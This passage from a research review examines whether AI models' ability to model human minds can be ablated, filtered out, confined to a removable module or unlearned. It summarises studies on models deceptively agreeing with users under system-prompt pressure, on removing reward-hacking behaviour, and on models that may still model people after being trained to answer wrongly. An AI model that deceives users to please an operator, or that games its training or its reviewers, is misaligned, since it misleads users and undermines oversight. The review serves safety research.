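Instead of looking for the right units or parameters, researchers can train a model to fail at a chosen task. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did this by adding small trainable matrices to a model and leaving its original parameters unchanged. For each question, training reduced the gap

log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of the wrong answer)

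It also penalized the new matrices for changing how the model processed ordinary text. The researchers removed 24 abilities one at a time from a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. After each removal, they tested the model on new questions from all 24 tasks to get a broad score.

| Removed ability | Score before | After | Broad score (intact: 0.497) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional understanding | 61.3% | 48.4% | 0.480 |
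| Moral reasoning | 94.4% | 19.4% | 0.480 |
| Dialogue | 82.5% | 0.0% | 0.413 |
| Common sense | 94.9% | 56.4% | 0.379 |
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.516 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% | 75.0% | 0.519 |
| Average of all 24 | 67.5% | 41.6% | 0.472 |

Mathematical computation was easy to separate from the rest. When its score fell to zero, the broad score rose slightly. Removing common sense lowered the broad score by nearly a quarter, and removing language generation raised perplexity from 11 to 51.

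None of the 24 tasks tests theory of mind. Emotional understanding comes closest, and removing it lowered the broad score by about 3%, compared with 5% for the average removal. But the target score fell only from 61.3% to 48.4%, or from 19 right answers out of 31 to 15, and a difference of four questions could easily be chance.

To show that a drop is specific to removing mind-modeling, we would need each task's score after removing other abilities of similar size, but Fu and colleagues report only the broad average.

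The very low scores also raise doubts about what the training removed. The moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to steal, had yes-or-no answers. A model that had lost the ability to judge would get about half right by guessing, so a score of 19.4% suggests that training taught it to prefer wrong answers. It may still have had the knowledge needed to answer correctly. This matters for safety, because a model trained to give wrong answers about people may still be able to model them.

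### Effects on arithmetic, logic and short programs

The most direct evidence on whether other work depends on social reasoning comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 9 on social reasoning, 9 on physical reasoning and 20 on formal reasoning. The formal tasks included arithmetic, logic and working out what a short program prints.

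To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used pairs of problems with different answers. One problem says that Ali has just won a competition, for example, and its partner says that Ali has just lost. Each neuron (here, a unit in a particular part of each layer) gets a score:

score = (activation on one version − activation on the other) × effect of that neuron on the answer

Tsvilodub and colleagues' method selects units only by their difference in activation, so it can pick a unit that responds to stories about minds but doesn't affect the answer. The other method also accounts for a unit's effect on the answer, which may be why it found more useful neurons.

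Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and tested the model on another. During that test, they replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on a version of the problem with a different answer. The table shows the average losses in percentage points.

| Neurons selected with | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
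| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disabling the social neurons lowered scores in other domains by 2.0 points. Across all domains, disabling one domain's neurons lowered scores in another by an average of 2.5 points. Relative to that average, disabling the social neurons had about zero specific effect outside social reasoning. The paper does not give separate figures for mathematics or code after the social neurons were disabled, but disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on formal tasks by only 1.9 points on average.

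This fits the idea that formal work can do without mind-modeling, but the removal was too weak to show it. Scores on social tasks fell by only 7.9 points. Removing neurons from other domains lowered those scores by 3.7 points, so the drop specific to social reasoning is (7.9 − 3.7) / 83, or about 5%, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The models kept most of their social ability, so their arithmetic could have remained intact even if it depended on that ability.

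The replacement activations also push a model towards a wrong answer, which is harsher than just removing information. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, setting the social neurons to zero instead of replacing their activations lowered social scores by only 1.5 points.

Replacing more neurons would have a larger effect, but would also do more damage in other domains. Averaged over all four domains in Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 0.1% of neurons lowered scores by 18.3 points in the targeted domain and 2.0 points in the others. Replacing 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

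Social reasoning may also be harder to remove because it is less unified. The neurons important for any two social tasks overlapped by 8.6% on average, the lowest figure for any domain. The nine tasks include judging emotions, social roles and manners. Only two concern beliefs or goals, such as what Ali wants if he goes to the gym every day, and none involves a false belief. These models may have no single part that does all their mind-modeling. Han and colleagues cite other work that built specialized modules into a model without reducing its reasoning performance. Such modules might be easier to switch off than scattered neurons.

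### Why software work and tutoring remain untested

We found no study that had a model write software for a client, prove theorems or tutor a student after this kind of ablation. Han and colleagues' formal tasks come closest, but each is a fully specified problem with a short answer. They can show whether formal reasoning shares neurons with social reasoning, but not how much worse a coding agent would handle a vague request. Jamaa and colleagues tested both mathematics and theory of mind, but ran the mathematics tests only after disabling units selected with arithmetic.

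Part of the reason is that these researchers mostly want to explain how networks work. Short questions with known answers suit that purpose, because a computer can score thousands of them after each ablation. A freelance software task or a tutoring session takes far longer to run and is harder to score.

Another obstacle is that researchers need access to a network's internals, which companies do not provide for their leading models. Most of the ablation studies used open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, some with only a billion parameters. Many of these would fail most freelance software tasks even when intact, so an ablation could hardly lower their scores. Newer open-weight models are strong enough to make the experiment more informative.

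Long tasks also magnify small amounts of general damage. Suppose an ablation gives an agent an extra 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step. Over 100 steps, it would avoid such a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The agent's score could fall sharply even if none of the loss came from removing mind-modeling. A fair control would remove something unrelated to mind-modeling while doing the same general damage, but current methods do not match removals that closely.

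Finally, most of these experiments test a single short answer, whereas a coding agent or tutor can reason in writing first. An agent that no longer automatically infers that a client hasn't seen the server logs might still work it out in a few sentences. An ablation that impairs mind-modeling in short answers might therefore impair it much less when the model can reason in writing first.

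## Keeping mind-modeling out during training, or away from the task

Researchers have had little success switching off mind-modeling once a model has learned it. Developers could instead try to keep a model from learning it, as they already do with some dangerous technical knowledge. Or they could let a model learn about people in general but limit what it finds out about the person it is working for. The methods for keeping out technical knowledge work well, but nobody seems to have tried them on mind-modeling as a whole, and there are reasons to expect worse results.

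### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models. They had a language model list telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

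The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed subject. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, physical common sense and reading comprehension. But they could still answer questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their ability to use information in the prompt.

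Removing whole documents also throws away harmless text. To remove medical knowledge more precisely, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual medical tokens. They either left the tokens visible but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 as much training as the placeholder model to predict medical text equally well, and about 1/30 as much as a model trained with whole documents removed. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

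### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Gradient routing leaves the unwanted text in the training data but controls which parts of the network learn from it. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient for every parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest form of training,

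change in parameter = −(learning rate) × mask × gradient

With a mask of 0, the parameter learns nothing from that text. With a mask of 1, it learns as usual.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version called selective gradient masking to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

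The resulting model was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without the biology articles. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with about 5% less compute. A stricter filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment reduced the model's knowledge of those subjects more than gradient masking did.

Gradient routing also works better when labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part began handling Spanish, the unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed that part too.

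In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be on or off, so a single training run yields 16 versions of the model. The method closely matched data filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

The researchers also tried labeling only half of the training data. To measure how much of a removed subject remained, they estimated how much of an ordinary model's training would be needed to predict text on that subject equally well. The share was 60% with gradient routing and 85% with filtering. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of language, which helps explain why even the lower figure is 60%. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*,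 the company has not used the method in any of its Claude models.

These experiments mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions. They did not test whether a model could still write software for a client or tutor a student, so it is unknown how much such work would suffer, even when the removed knowledge is purely technical. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) also got gradient routing to work on a behavior, cheating on training tasks, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*.

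### Unlearning a social behavior

Unlearning starts from a finished model. Developers collect examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then train it to stop producing what it should forget while still producing the rest. Unlearned abilities usually return after a little further training, much sooner than the model would learn abilities it never had.

*Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) points out that most tests of unlearning concern facts or technical capabilities. It also warns that a model can appear to have forgotten something when it is only refusing to answer. A model that refused every question about what people believe could likewise still be modeling those beliefs when it does other tasks.

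Fu and colleagues came close to unlearning a social ability when they tried to remove emotional understanding, but the drop in that score was small enough to be chance. Tang and Khanna (2026) report a clearer result in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They tried to stop two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1, from stating things the models did not hold to be true.

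In most of the training examples, the model first answered a factual question correctly when asked plainly. A user who had stated a wrong answer then asked the same question, and a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) told the model to agree with the user. If the model now endorsed the wrong answer, the pair became a training example.

The simplest training method taught the models to give the same response under pressure as they had given without pressure. This nearly eliminated the deception, but the models also started to ignore harmless instructions. Tang and Khanna then developed a second method, PACT, which added a short note to the model's reasoning that identified the pressure and committed the model to answering on the merits. PACT also included training examples with harmless system prompts.

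| Model and measure | Before | Simple method | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ: deceptive answers | 66.6% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| QwQ: system-prompt instructions followed | 94.2% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| QwQ: secrets kept, out of 30 | 27 | 2 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1: deceptive answers | 50.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1: system-prompt instructions followed | 82.4% | 54.8% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1: secrets kept, out of 30 | 28 | 2 | 25 |

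The secrets were things a user might reasonably want kept, such as a surprise. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by no more than four points with either method, so those tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

PACT also had a drawback. When a user suggested the correct answer to a question that QwQ could not answer alone, the model accepted it 82% of the time before training but only 30% afterwards. Tang and Khanna consider this reasonable, because the model cannot tell a right suggestion from a wrong one in such cases.

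This experiment removed a behavior but not the ability underlying it. PACT worked better than the simple method because it taught the models to notice what the user wanted and not give in to it. Removing the ability to notice this would probably harm instruction-following at least as much as the simple method did.

### Why minds are a harder target than virology

The filtering and routing experiments targeted subjects of limited scope. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia training text, and the four technical subjects together made up about 1% of Roland and colleagues' general data. Documents on such subjects also tend to use distinctive words.

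Evidence about minds is much more widespread. Stories and conversations are full of it, but so is technical writing, including the scientific papers that MIRI would reduce to bare facts. A comment in a program may explain that users click a button twice because they think the first click failed. Even a simple instruction shows that somebody wants something, and its omissions show what they assume the reader already knows. A filter that removed all of this would also remove the examples that teach a model to follow instructions.

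Better classifiers would not solve this problem. Anthropic has tried identifying dangerous documents with a model trained on the dangerous subject. If that model predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably concerns the subject. A similar model specialized in minds might flag nearly every novel, interview and chat log.

Removing only the most obvious passages, such as stories about false beliefs, would leave plenty of text from which a model could learn about minds. A model may need very little. In an early example cited by Rathi and Radford, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

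Research on when models start to pass false-belief tasks also suggests that the ability does not come from a small set of documents. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of models at different points in their training. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, but they were trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models. Among the Olmo 2 models, only those with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, and only late in the first and main stage of training. They had generally learned earlier to report plain facts about a scene, such as where an object was.

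The ability therefore seems to need both a large model and a lot of text. But the study does not show which texts mattered, and a late rise could also come from a few documents that only a well-trained model can learn from. In 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* suggested a future experiment to test which kinds of training text improve theory of mind. According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), there is some evidence that exposure to language helps people reason about mental states too, though not all of that evidence is causal.

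The same results create a practical problem for the filtering experiment. O'Brien and colleagues' models have the same design as one of the Pythia models. At that scale, even the unfiltered model might do so badly on false-belief tasks that filtering would have almost no ability to remove. A useful test would probably need a larger and more expensive training run.

Gradient routing has worked where most of the text had nothing to do with the ability being removed. It may seem more promising for mind-modeling because nobody could label every passage that reveals something about a mind, but if most text counted as evidence about minds, the removable part of the model would have to hold much of what the model knows about language, and deleting it would leave little. Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily. Mind-modeling probably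 overlaps with understanding indirect speech, since Tsvilodub and colleagues found that disabling the same units harmed both.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. This would help explain why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. Mind-modeling is an ability rather than a tendency, but the text a model could learn it from is spread at least as widely.

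These methods are better suited to a narrower target. Developers could, for instance, filter out manuals on manipulation or descriptions of how reviewers check AI systems. The model could still follow instructions, but it would have a harder time learning particular ways of fooling people. It might still work some of them out from its general knowledge of people, so the filter would offer much less protection than removing that knowledge would.

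### Training without human text

The surest way to exclude what people have written about minds is to train on no human text. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Dreamer, a DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without watching any human play, although people chose the milestones that earned it rewards.

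Synthetic formal data can replace human examples in some mathematics. For AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, DeepMind automatically generated about 100 million geometry theorems and proofs and trained a small language model on them. The model, working with a program that made logical deductions, solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language.

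As that translation suggests, the main loss is the ability to follow ordinary instructions. Nobody can ask AlphaZero to go easy on a beginner, for example. To give such a system a new task, someone has to write down rules, a reward or a formal statement. The system also cannot read a bug report or explain its answer. Even specified work mostly reaches ChatGPT as a request in ordinary language.

A language model could translate requests for such a system, much as one translated problems into Lean for AlphaProof's training. This would reintroduce a component that learned from people, but it might be much weaker than the system that solves the problem. STEM AI would be a different compromise, because it would learn from technical material that people wrote.

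Synthetic data can still teach a model about human minds. If a language model writes the training text, the text carries much of what that model learned from people. In one of Roland and colleagues' experiments, the synthetic data were two million children's stories, a genre in which characters constantly want and believe things.

Self-play also doesn't prevent a system from modeling other agents, because predicting them may help it win. But what it learns may not apply to people, as results from the Diplomacy agent DORA suggest. So a system trained without human data might be bad at predicting people but still able to learn about them if it met them often enough.

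### Limiting what the system learns about its user

Developers can restrict what a model receives instead of changing what it can do, most simply by withholding personal data and memories of past sessions. This guarantees that the withheld records don't affect the model's work. But the model can still learn about the user from the current request. Someone who asks why a program "does nothing when I press the green arrow" is probably a beginner, and a model can infer this without a profile. This may be why removing personalization barely weakened persuasion in the large political study.

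A stronger restriction is to give the solver, the system that does the work, only a written specification. A person or another AI system talks to the client and writes down what the software must do. If the solver has no other information about the client, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality limits what its work can reflect:

I(client; output) ≤ I(client; specification)

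Here I(A; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A. Suppose the specification for a booking system consists of ten yes-or-no choices, such as whether customers can cancel online. The finished software can then reveal at most ten bits about the client, no matter how capable the solver is.

A long specification in the client's own words may reveal far more, including what worries the client and how much they know about programming, and each correction adds information. The limit also applies only to this client. A solver trained on ordinary text still knows a lot about people in general, and could design a booking page that pressures customers into paying for extras.

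The drawback of this restriction is that the solver cannot question the client directly. Some requirements emerge late, as in the conversations behind SWE-Clar, so whoever writes the specification would have to stay available and revise it.

Developers can also keep the user model in a separate component, as ToM-SWE does with its second agent. This guarantees less than a written specification, but it puts the long-term profile in one place, where the user can read, correct or delete it. Developers can record everything the component passes to the solver, and could go further by allowing only messages in a fixed form, such as the name of a preferred software library.

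Modeling the user in a separate component does not stop the solver from forming its own model of the user. ToM-SWE's coding agent, for example, can form one from the user's messages. Even a solver that saw only the name of a library could guess something about the user's experience. The separation is stronger if the solver gets a written specification instead of the conversation, and the two restrictions work well together.

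None of these restrictions is enough if the developer trains the solver on people's approval. In Kumar and Garrabrant's transit example, a city could hide its reviewers' names and past decisions from the solver, but if the reviewers' verdicts set the solver's reward, training would still favor whatever they approve. Keeping the solver ignorant of its reviewers therefore requires a reward from another source, such as measured travel times.

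If researchers could confine mind-modeling to a removable module, one training run might supply both the system that talks to the user, with the module on, and the solver, with it off. The first system could have a narrow job and little power to act, but it would still need close oversight, because it would know the most about the user and be in the best position to manipulate them.
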